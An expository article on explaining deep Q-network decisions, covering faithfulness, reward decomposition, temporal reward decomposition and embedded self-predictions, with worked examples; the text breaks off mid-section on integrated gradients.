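# Explaining deep Q-networks by their own predictions: faithfulness, and the comparison with saliency maps

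## Deep Q-networks and what it means to explain one faithfully

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action an agent, such as the player in a video game, could take next. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the first DQNs at DeepMind and trained them on seven Atari games from little more than the screen image, the score and the list of legal moves. The networks beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a 2015 version used the same network design and settings for every game and did better than earlier machine-learning methods on 43 games out of 49.

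A DQN that plays a game learns its strategy in training. The strategy is in the network's weights, where a person cannot read it, so we cannot see directly why the paddle moves left rather than right. Two families of methods are used to explain such moves. One breaks down the network's reward predictions by which rewards are predicted, when, and by way of which situations, and offers these as the agent's reasons. The other takes the trained network unchanged and produces a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of the screen that most affect the output. How far either should count as a reason depends on how a DQN gets from a screen to a move.

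### From reward to action

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of repeated time steps. At each step, the agent is in some state s (for an Atari game, roughly what is on the screen), takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a new state s′. The environment determines the probability of each new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

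The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect after taking it and following the policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, given that the agent starts in state s with action a. Q-learning estimates these values by trial and error. It begins with arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

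Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old guess was 5, the step brought a reward of 1, and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 6. With γ = 0.9, the reward and the discounted future value add up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and with α = 0.1 the guess moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.14. After many such corrections, the estimated value of an action also reflects rewards that it leads to many steps later.

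Q-learning is model-free, meaning it never builds a simulation of the game. A trained DQN therefore holds summaries of the future, rather than a sequence of predicted screens that an engineer could print out. Any explanation method that shows the future in more detail has to learn that detail separately or get it from a simulator.

For a small task, the Q-values fit in a table. Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table, so a DQN uses a neural network instead, which can generalise to screens that were not in its training data. The network of Mnih and colleagues takes the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each legal action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). A single pass therefore gives every Q-value needed to choose an action.

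Two additions stabilize training. The first is a replay buffer, which stores recent experience (one million frames in the 2013 work). The algorithm learns from random batches of 32 stored steps because consecutive steps are too similar. The second is a target network, a separate copy of the network that computes the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′). Without this copy, every change to the network's weights would also shift the target it is trained toward. The algorithm refreshes the copy only once every fixed number of steps (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016, *Graying the black box*). Training then reduces the squared difference between the main network's estimate and the target.

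The agent takes the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value. (During training it also makes random moves to explore, and there is no reason to find for those.) The greedy choice depends only on the differences between Q-values, since adding 100 to every Q-value in a state would not change it. An explanation therefore needs to account for the preference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), the margin by which action a ranks above action b.

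This is why a DQN's predictions look like natural evidence of its reasons. In many systems a forecast is a by-product that may or may not bear on what the system does, but a DQN decides by comparing forecasts. For example, an agent might move left because its network assigned 5.2 to left and 4.9 to right. That explanation is certainly true but nearly useless. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, remark that such values "provide little insight" into the agent's reasoning.

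### What a single Q-value leaves out

But very different futures can add up to the same number. With γ = 0.9, 7.29 could come from an immediate reward of 7.29, a reward of 9 in two steps, or a reward of 10 in three. It could also be 9.29 points from coins less 2 for damage, or 7.29 from coins and no damage.

In training, Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so that one learning rate would suit all the games. A Q-value from such a network therefore predicts scoring events, discounted for delay, rather than the expected score in points. Zahavy and colleagues describe how this affects Seaquest, a submarine game with a large bonus for bringing six rescued divers to the surface. Clipping shrinks the bonus, which is one reason the game is hard for a DQN. Theirs scored about 5,000, while human experts reach about 100,000.

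A Q-value also doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) give an example from a small taxi game, where the agent must collect a passenger and drop them off. They compared the future states expected after the best and second-best actions and found two distinct plans that were equally good. The plans could not be distinguished from the Q-values alone, which they call value ambiguity.

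A wider notion of prediction offers a way to recover the missing detail. A generalized value function, or GVF, forecasts the discounted future total of any feature one cares to name:

Q_F(s,a) = E[ F(s₀,a₀) + γF(s₁,a₁) + γ²F(s₂,a₂) + … ]

F might be the fuel burnt at each step, or it might be 1 whenever the agent is in a certain region, in which case the GVF forecasts the discounted time spent there. If F is the reward, and the policy and discount stay the same, the GVF is the Q-value. The Q-value is therefore one of indefinitely many GVFs, and it is the one that determines the agent's choice. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) introduced GVFs for a robot learning thousands of such forecasts. It defines them a little more broadly, so that one can also choose when the counting stops and what final amount is added at that point. In its example, a player who wants to know how many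 more moves a game will last counts 1 for every move and adds nothing at the end.

A GVF's feature, policy and discount define what it predicts, but they don't explain why the network outputs a particular value in a given state. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* (Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, 2022) makes this distinction. When a prediction is a weighted sum of readable inputs, the weights show where it came from, but they no longer do once a neural network transforms the inputs first. An explanation built on predictions can therefore account for the last step of a decision without explaining how the network produced those predictions.

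### Faithful, accurate, plausible

An explanation of a DQN's choice can be faithful in three senses. It can be faithful to the network's computation, meaning that it describes the quantities that produced the choice. It can be faithful to the preference, meaning that the reasons it lists add up to the margin between the two actions being compared. Or it can be faithful to the future, meaning that its forecasts come true. An explanation can be faithful in one of these senses and in neither of the others, though people tend to assume that the three go together.

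In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation of a language-processing model faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and plausible if people find it convincing. These terms are useful for DQNs too, but a DQN's reasons are themselves forecasts, which can be wrong, so we also need to ask whether they are accurate. Sutton and colleagues call a learned value accurate to the extent that it matches the true value function. That function gives the average return from following the policy, so one unlucky episode does not make a prediction inaccurate.

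A hypothetical delivery robot must choose between a left and a right corridor. Its Q-value for each is a learned forecast of the delivery reward minus a learned forecast of the collision penalty. The network computes 10 − 0 = 10 for the left corridor and 10 − 3 = 7 for the right, so the robot goes left. But since training ended, staff have started parking a trolley in the left corridor, and the robot hits it nearly every time, while the right corridor is clear.

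"It went left because it predicted fewer collisions there" is a faithful explanation even though the prediction is false, because the whole margin of 3 comes from the collision forecast. "It went left because that is the shorter way to the lift" is plausible and may well be correct about the building, but it is unfaithful because distance was not part of the sum. If an engineer trained a second network on last week's data and it correctly forecast the crash on the left, that forecast would not explain the choice either, because the robot doesn't use it. It would also make no sense as a reason for going left. Finally, an explanation that credits 2 points of the margin to speed and 1 to battery life is unfaithful even though the points add up to 3, because the robot didn't compute the margin that way.

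An engineer repairing the robot needs the faithful account, and its false forecast is the most valuable part because it shows what to retrain, but someone standing in the left corridor would rather have the accurate account.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real grounds. They advise against using people's opinions of an explanation to test its faithfulness, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better because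 they would learn to distrust the cases with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would not show what the model used.

They are equally wary of the claim that a model is interpretable by design. They argue that this claim is unproven until someone has tested it by the same methods that apply to explanations added afterwards. This applies directly to DQNs designed so that decisions pass through readable predictions. The design is a good argument for faithfulness, but only for the part of the network it constrains.

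There is less agreement on how to run such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on a few assumptions, which they do not claim are true, and some suit DQNs better than others. One is that two models which always make the same decisions must reason the same way. This is hard to accept for an agent that only compares totals. Two networks could pick the same action in every state, one because it forecasts more coins and the other because it forecasts less damage, and a good explanation should distinguish them. Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly wherever its inputs and decisions are similar. This is more reasonable, although it is hard to say which inputs count as similar in a game. In Seaquest, as Zahavy and colleagues note, a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver aboard, which determines whether it refills its air or loses a life when it surfaces.

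*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models, proposes a more practical criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This can be measured, but it is probably best treated as a necessary sign of faithfulness rather than a definition, since a rule of thumb that merely correlates with the robot's turns would also help an observer predict them. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will deviate from it somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs than whether it is faithful at all.

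### The two families

Prediction-based methods try to recover information that the single Q-value leaves out. Some learn a separate Q-value for each type of reward (reward decomposition), while others split the total by time step or predict which states the agent will reach. Most of them change the agent or its training. Saliency methods try to identify the pixels that the output depends on, and many need only a trained network. The two kinds of method therefore explain somewhat different things. In the robot's case, a prediction-based explanation would name the predicted collision, while a saliency map might show which part of the camera image led to that prediction. But they are alternative answers for a person who asks why the agent acted as it did.

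Researchers have given saliency maps more attention. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action. Among those that explain single actions, 54 rate the importance of features of the current state, and 32 of these use saliency maps. Another 31 explain an action by its expected outcomes. Of these, 16 describe future states and 10 describe rewards, eight of them by reward decomposition. Only four works combine both approaches.

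The figures cover all reinforcement learning, not only DQNs, and they measure how much researchers have published, not how well the methods work. The lead of saliency maps is also smaller than it first appears. Fifteen of the 32 rely on attention mechanisms, mostly extra modules built into the network to make it focus on parts of the image, so they too change the agent they explain. The other 17 perturb the input or trace gradients through the network.

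Researchers are still developing both kinds of explanation. *TalkToAgent* (2025) presents a system that answers questions about an agent with either kind, by scoring the importance of each input or by splitting the Q-value into parts. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) argues that explanations confined to one time step cannot reveal a poor decision whose effects emerge later. It instead builds a tree of possible futures under the agent's policy, and demonstrates this on traffic control. Direct comparisons remain scarce. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely in the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of any other method for reinforcement learning.

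## The case for splitting the Q-value into parts that add up

The hypothetical delivery robot kept separate forecasts of the delivery reward and the collision penalty, but an ordinary DQN learns only one forecast of the total. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed training a DQN to forecast each part of the reward separately, as the robot did.

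They start from the way people write reward functions. A reward for the strategy game Dota 2, for instance, adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. The designer knows the separate amounts, but the agent only receives their sum. Reward decomposition gives the agent the separate amounts instead. If R_c is the reward of type c, the whole reward is R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a), where Σ_c means adding up over all the types. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the Q-value splits in the same way:

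Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

Q_c(s,a) is the discounted future reward of type c alone. The network has a separate set of outputs for each type, and the agent adds up the parts for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The main argument for the method is that the explanation consists of the same numbers the agent adds up and compares, so there is no need to fit a second model that might not match the agent.

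### Every part has to follow the same policy

The parts make sense as reasons only if they all describe the same future. The update that Juozapaitis and colleagues use therefore finds the greedy action in the new state from the total, and then moves every part toward its own value for that action:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′,a′)

Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺) − Q_c(s,a) ]

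Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where its delivery forecast is 10 for left and 8 for right, and its collision forecast is −6 for left and −1 for right. The totals are 4 and 7, so the greedy action is to go right. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the update moves the delivery part toward 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the collision part toward 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. These targets add up to 6.3, or 0.9 × 7, the target ordinary Q-learning would use.

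If each part ran its own Q-learning, with its own maximum, the delivery part would move toward 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the collision part would still move toward −0.9. To get the sum, 8.1, the robot would have to turn left for the delivery and right for safety at the same time, which it can't do. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already pointed out that training the parts separately in this way produces suboptimal behaviour overall.

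van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted that drawback because they wanted faster learning, not explanations. Their architecture, HRA, reached above-human performance in Ms. Pac-Man. In a simpler task, collecting fruit on a grid, it did best when every part forecast the reward from taking an action and then moving at random. The agent beat a DQN with an identical network by comparing these forecasts, although they did not describe what it was going to do. Good play is therefore no guarantee that the parts are accurate. This matters for some later work, because *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which includes a user study, builds on HRA.

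Russell and Zimdars instead trained each part with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates toward the value of the action the agent actually takes next. This makes the parts consistent with one another, but they describe a policy that still makes random exploratory moves. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that reducing exploration is not a simple fix, because a contrastive explanation also needs good values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

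For their own update, they proved that every part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The standard proofs for Q-learning already show that the total converges. The parts needed a new argument because the greedy action keeps changing early in training, so there is no fixed policy under which to evaluate them. The proof covers Q-values stored in a table but not those computed by a neural network, so support for the deep version has to come from experiments.

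The main experiment uses Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and two treasures, which is small enough to calculate the true parts exactly. With the shared greedy action, the learned parts converged to almost no error and the agent found the best route. The Sarsa version did equally well, but HRA's parts stayed far from the true values. In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until the episode ran out. Taking the treasure ends the episode, but after walking into the wall the agent could in principle still fetch the gold, so the gold part gave that move a high value. The treasure part gave both moves about the same value, so walking into the wall had the higher total. That total included both the gold and the treasure, though the agent collected neither.

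This is good evidence against HRA's parts, but weaker evidence that a deep network learns correct parts. The Cliffworld networks were linear and their only input was a marker for the agent's cell, which makes them equivalent to a lookup table.

### Reasons for and against an action

Once the agent has learned the parts, a contrastive explanation takes one subtraction for each type:

Δ_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

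Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of these differences a reward difference explanation, or RDX. A positive entry is a reason for choosing a over b, a negative entry is a reason against, and the entries add up exactly to the preference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). The idea goes back to a paper from the same group, *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018). *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for radio networks, still presents it as the way to explain an agent by its rewards.

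The subtraction matters because a large part can be irrelevant to the choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reward that the agent will receive in nearly the same amount whatever it does. That reward dominates the Q-value but hardly affects the decision. Viewers who see only the raw parts, as in the "reward bars" that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested on people, have to make the comparison themselves.

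With ten or more types, an RDX becomes hard to read. The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, shortens it to the smallest set of points in favour of an action that outweighs all the points against it. To find this set, one adds up the sizes of the negative entries to get the total disadvantage d, then takes the positive entries from the largest down until their sum exceeds d.

If an RDX has the entries +5, +3, +1, −4 and −1, the preference is 4. The negative entries add up to −5, so the positive entries in the MSX must total more than 5. The +5 alone is not enough, but +5 and +3 total 8, so the MSX consists of those two. It leaves out the +1 because the other two already outweigh the negative entries. The MSX therefore proves which action ranks higher, but not by how much.

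The full definition adds a second set, which explains why the first one needs so many entries. It is the smallest set of points against that together outweigh the chosen points without the smallest of them, which here sum to 8 − 3 = 5. The example has no such set, because the points against total exactly 5. If the last entry were −2 instead of −1, the set would contain both points against, which would total 6 and so outweigh the +5.

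An earlier definition by Khan, Poupart and Black gave every reason left out of the explanation its lowest possible value, which leads to longer explanations. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values the agent predicted, reasoning that its preference rests on those and not on the worst case. The number of entries in an MSX varies. If the margin is narrow, it may need every entry. If every entry favours the chosen action, both sets are empty, which means the agent predicts that the action is better in all respects.

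Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these explanations on Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. They split its reward into eight types: a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, two penalties for using fuel, and four shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for being near the pad. The agent learned to land reliably. But near the pad, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there. The same was true at most other decision points. An engineer would want to know this because shaping rewards are only a means to a good landing, and the agent's scores and single Q-values would not have revealed it.

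Separating the Q-value into parts also exposed a fault in training. The HRA agent predicted large positive values for some types of reward that can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, it pushed some values slightly above zero, and the error grew because each update builds on earlier estimates. The error would have been harder to notice in a single Q-value, which combines all the reward types.

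These are case studies by the method's inventors, and they show what an expert can notice with it. They do not test whether masking a part changes the agent's choice.

### Splitting by time

Reward decomposition can't be applied directly to most Atari games, because the agent sees only changes in the score. But every reward also arrives at some time step, whether or not anyone has given it a name. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, use this for temporal reward decomposition, or TRD. In place of one Q-value per action, the network outputs a list of N + 1 numbers:

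v(s,a) = ( E[r₀], E[γr₁], … , E[γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁], E[everything from step N on] )

Each of the first N entries (N is written as n in the subscript) is the discounted reward expected at one future step. The last entry is the expected sum of all later discounted rewards. The Q-value is defined as the expected sum of all discounted future rewards, so the entries add up to it by the same rule about averages that justifies the split by type. The agent adds up each action's list and takes the action with the highest total.

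Towers and colleagues illustrate the method with a drone on a small grid (γ = 0.95). The drone can go down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or go up and find a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end of the path.

| Path | Now | In 1 step | In 2 steps | In 3 steps | In 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
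| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The Q-values show only that down is slightly better. The lists show that both paths bring 4 points before discounting and that down is better because its points come sooner. Subtracting the other path's list from down's gives a contrastive explanation: gains of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86 over the next three steps and a loss of about 2.44 in the fourth. All three gains are needed to outweigh the loss, so an MSX would be no shorter here. A split by type would be equally correct, with 3.52 from coins against 3.26 from treasure, but it wouldn't show that the difference comes from timing.

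To train the lists, Towers and colleagues rely on the fact that a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. They take the list for the greedy action in the new state, multiply it by γ and shift every entry one place along. The reward that the agent has just received fills the empty first place, and the two entries at the end merge into one. Written out for the list entries v₀ to v_N, the targets are:

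y₀ = r

yᵢ = γ vᵢ₋₁(s′,a⁺), for i from 1 to N − 1

y_N = γ [ v_{N−1}(s′,a⁺) + v_N(s′,a⁺) ]

After the drone's first move down, for example, the coins are 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away, so a correct list for the new state is (1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0). Multiplying this list by 0.95, shifting it one place to the right and putting the reward of 0 in front gives (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81), which is the list in the table. The loss is the average squared difference between corresponding entries of the predicted and target lists. The targets add up to r plus γ times the new state's Q-value, so the total is still trained as it would be in a DQN.

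Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum of the entries with the usual DQN loss. The network failed to learn the correct entries because wrong entries can still have the right sum. In the drone's case, the list (3.52, 0, 0, 0, 0) would incur no error, although it predicts that all the points will come at once. So parts that add up are not enough to make an explanation informative. The entries of a TRD list and the parts in reward decomposition mean what their labels suggest because each is trained on its own target.

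A list with an entry for every step becomes unwieldy in long games. TRD can instead let each entry cover a block of w steps. With blocks of five, for example, six entries cover 30 steps. This keeps the network small, but the explanation no longer shows which step in a block brings a reward.

### Retraining Atari agents

TRD changes the network, so it is of little use if the agent then plays worse. Towers and colleagues used DQNs that other researchers had already trained as teachers, one for each new TRD agent. The TRD agent first trained for a million steps on the teacher's stored experience and then for four million steps in the game, with an extra term in the loss that pulled its choices toward the teacher's. Towers reports in his thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), that this training took about a tenth of the frames that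 the original agents needed. The scores below are for lists of 25 single steps plus the final entry.

| Game | Teacher (DQN) | TRD agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324.0 | 1,444.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433.0 | 2,756.0 |

The TRD agents scored 3, 9 and 13 per cent higher than their teachers. This suggests that TRD did not noticeably harm play, but it does not show that TRD improves it, because each figure comes from a single training run and the new agents could build on the teachers' experience. Further runs, repeated three times with different list lengths and block sizes, also came close to the teachers' scores. Training was about 10 per cent slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because it involved querying the teacher, which is not needed after training.

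Longer lists did not hurt performance. This surprised Towers, who had expected so many interlinked forecasts to be harder to learn. He suspects the early training on the teacher's experience kept the forecasts consistent with one another. If so, the results may not apply to agents that learn with TRD from scratch.

The resulting forecasts, which cover the next 40 steps, look sensible. In Space Invaders the agent predicts a reward every eight or nine steps, roughly as often as it can hit an alien, and in Breakout about every 15. Because the clipped rewards are either 0 or 1 in these examples, each entry (with the discount removed) is also the predicted probability of scoring at that step. The next two hits in Space Invaders appear as sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the fourth is spread out between 30 and 40 steps ahead. In Seaquest, the agent predicts an earlier reward if it fires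 than if it waits, and no difference after that. This suggests that an agent that doesn't fire now will fire a moment later. Towers and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM, a saliency method, to single entries of the list to see which parts of the screen affect the predictions of near and distant rewards.

### What the splits cost

Splitting a Q-value by type of reward requires rewards that come in types, and many tasks don't provide them. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) notes that most robotic tasks reward only success or failure, so it ties rewards to properties of the objects involved, such as their shape and colour. This changes the task for the sake of the explanation. *TalkToAgent* has a language model rewrite the code of the reward function to return its components separately, which works if such code exists and adds up distinct quantities.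 *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead discovers the types during training, in Atari games such as Seaquest, where the agent receives points for shooting sharks and rescuing divers as a single score. But the learned components are unlabelled, so someone still has to work out what each one stands for.

Both kinds of split also require retraining, which can affect performance more than it did in the Atari results. MacGlashan and colleagues added reward decomposition to soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions in which a separate network learns to choose actions with high Q-values. A straightforward version did significantly worse than the original across eight tasks. One cause resembled HRA's mistake. The algorithm gets two estimates of each Q-value from separate networks and uses the lower one to avoid overestimation, and the first version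 picked the lower estimate separately for each part. Taking all the parts from whichever network had the lower total worked better. The parts' updates to the shared weights also conflicted, so combining them required a special method. With both fixes, the agent did slightly better than the original on average, though its results varied more.

Retraining also means that the explanation may not give the original DQN's reasons. Towers suggests that a TRD agent can either replace the original DQN or serve as an explainer for it, since the two have similar Q-values. If it replaces the DQN, its list contains the numbers it uses to make its own choices. If it only explains the DQN, its predictions play no part in the DQN's choices, like the forecasts of the engineer's second network in the robot example.

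The parts also don't show what the agent would do if its priorities changed. For example, doubling the fuel part doesn't show how the lander would behave if the fuel penalty were doubled. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the parts forecast rewards under the agent's current policy, whereas an agent retrained with a larger fuel penalty would follow a different policy and have different forecasts for every type of reward.

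TRD works without named rewards, but it doesn't show what a reward is for. A peak 15 steps ahead shows that the agent expects to score then, but a viewer has to know the game to guess how. In Seaquest, with clipped rewards, the peak could be a shark or a diver. If the next reward lies beyond the N steps, all the expected reward falls into the last entry, so TRD is a poor fit for games where rewards are rare.

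*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two splits into a forecast for each type of reward at each future step. For the drone, that would give both the coins and their timing. However, the method learns these forecasts for an existing policy, which doesn't use them to choose its actions.

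## The case for making the agent decide through named predictions

One weakness of explaining an existing policy with forecasts is that the policy never uses them. Lin and colleagues argue that a difference between predicted futures explains an agent's preference only if the agent uses those predictions to form it. They make the same objection to a 2018 method by van der Waa and colleagues, which simulates the policy after each action and compares the outcomes. The agent doesn't use these simulations to choose actions, and they can take a lot of computation or be impossible to run.

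Reward decomposition meets this requirement, but it requires rewards that are divided into types. Lin and colleagues instead let the designer choose any measurable features of the game. The agent learns to predict the future totals of these features and computes its Q-values from the predictions alone. They call this embedded self-prediction, or ESP, because the predictions are part of the Q-value computation and concern the agent's own future behaviour.

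### From features to a Q-value

An ESP agent has two networks, one after the other. The first takes the state and an action and outputs a vector of n GVFs, one for each feature. The second, the combining function C, turns the vector into a Q-value:

Q_F(s,a) = ( Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a), … , Qₙ(s,a) )

Q(s,a) = C( Q_F(s,a) )

The combining function takes only the predictions as input, so two actions with the same predictions get the same Q-value. The main argument for treating the predictions as the agent's reasons is that the state can affect the choice only by changing a prediction.

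For Lunar Lander, the designers chose eight features: the changes in the craft's distance from the pad, speed and tilt; the use of the main and side engines; whether each of the two legs is in the goal position; and whether the craft has landed safely. In CartPole, a simpler game, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Its eight features mark safer and more dangerous regions for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, so the GVFs forecast the discounted time spent in each region.

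Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and C adds them up. If the GVFs have a discount factor of zero, they reduce to the current features, so the agent works like older systems that compute Q-values from hand-made features.

A weighted sum is the easiest combining function to read, but it cannot represent some relations between predictions. In Tug of War, the strategy game that Lin and colleagues built for their hardest test, the first player to destroy either of the opponent's two bases wins. Destroying one base completely is therefore worth much more than half-destroying both, yet a sum that weights the bases equally gives the two outcomes the same value. Lin and colleagues use a neural network for C instead, which can represent such relations but has no fixed weight for each prediction to show a user.

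### Two losses kept apart

The training algorithm, ESP-DQN, follows the ordinary DQN closely. One difference is that its replay buffer stores the feature values F(s,a) along with the reward. For each stored step in a random batch, the target network (marked here with a minus sign) picks the greedy action a⁺ in the new state and supplies two targets:

y_F = F(s,a) + γ Q⁻_F(s′,a⁺)

y = r + β Q⁻(s′,a⁺)

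The predictions and the reward can have different discount factors, γ and β. If the step ends the episode, the targets are just F(s,a) and r. The first loss, the squared difference between y_F and the predicted vector, trains only the GVF network. The second loss, the squared difference between y and the Q-value, trains only the combining function, which treats the predictions as fixed inputs.

The delivery robot example shows how the targets for the predictions and the Q-value are related. Let the robot's two features count deliveries and collisions, and let C be 10 times the deliveries minus 3 times the collisions. The robot hits a trolley, which gives a reward of −3. In the new state, the target network predicts 0.8 deliveries and 0.1 collisions for the greedy action, so its Q-value is 8 − 0.3 = 7.7. If both discount factors are 0.9, the targets for the predictions are 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 =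 0.72 deliveries and 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 collisions. The target for the Q-value is −3 + 0.9 × 7.7 = 3.93. Applying C to the first two targets also gives 7.2 − 3.27 = 3.93, because C already has the right weights. If C gave collisions too little weight, the reward loss would correct the weight without changing the collision prediction.

This separation protects the meaning of the predictions. If the reward loss could also change the GVF network, it could push the "collisions" output up or down whenever that improved the Q-values, and the output might gradually stop counting collisions. Something similar happened to TRD when Towers and colleagues trained only the total. The drawback is that the GVF network can't learn from the reward. If a fact about the state matters for the reward but doesn't affect any of the chosen features, the agent can't use it.

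### Predictions that change what they predict

The GVFs forecast what will happen if the agent keeps taking greedy actions, but those actions depend on the Q-values, which depend on the GVFs. If the robot learns to predict more collisions in the left corridor, it starts going right, and its forecasts for every state that leads to the junction are out of date. Updating those forecasts can change the policy again. Ordinary Q-learning also updates estimates from other estimates, but here the agent learns the combining function and its inputs at the same time, so it was not obvious that training would converge.

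Lin and colleagues prove that it does for a version that uses tables instead of networks. One table holds a prediction vector for every state and action. The other holds the outputs of the combining function. It can't have an entry for every possible vector, so a function h sorts the vectors into a finite number of bins, for instance by rounding. The theorem then needs three assumptions:

- The usual Q-learning conditions on exploration and learning rates hold.
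- A small enough change to a vector leaves it in the same bin. (Rounding satisfies this except at the edges between bins, so in practice the predictions must not settle on an edge.)
- The features and bins are "Bellman sufficient". This means that if one round of exact updates puts two state-action pairs in the same bin, the same round must also give them equal Q-values.

The third assumption requires the designer to choose features that account for differences in Q-values. If the robot's only feature counted deliveries, two corridors could have the same delivery forecast but different collision penalties. They would share a bin although their Q-values differ, and no combining function could distinguish them.

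Under these assumptions, if there are enough updates between refreshes of the target tables, the greedy policy converges to the optimal policy with probability 1, and the predictions end up within any margin of error chosen in advance. The proof avoids circularity by relying on the target tables staying fixed between refreshes. This lets the prediction table settle first, and once each vector stays in its bin, the combining table settles too. Each interval therefore approximates one exact update of all the Q-values, and a long series of such updates leads to the optimal policy. After that, the agent only has to learn predictions for a fixed policy.

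The proof treats the learning rates as if they restarted in every interval. If they instead shrink over the whole run, a fixed number of updates changes the tables less and less, and the proof as written no longer holds. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the targets change after every update. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, but neither does the standard convergence proof for Q-learning, and DQNs often work anyway. The theorem shows that, in principle, the circularity need not prevent convergence, but whether a deep ESP agent learns well has to be tested by experiment.

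### Giving each prediction its share

To explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, one starts with the differences between their predictions, Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,b). These are in different units, such as metres and engine firings, and they don't show how much each difference mattered. Lin and colleagues therefore give each one a weight Wᵢ, and call the explanation sound if the weighted differences account for the whole preference:

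Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = W₁Δ₁ + W₂Δ₂ + … + WₙΔₙ

If C is a weighted sum, its weights satisfy this equation. If C is a neural network, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced to measure how much each input contributes to a network's output. The method compares an input with a baseline, such as a completely black picture when the input is an image. Here the question "why a rather than b?" determines the baseline, which is the predictions for action b.

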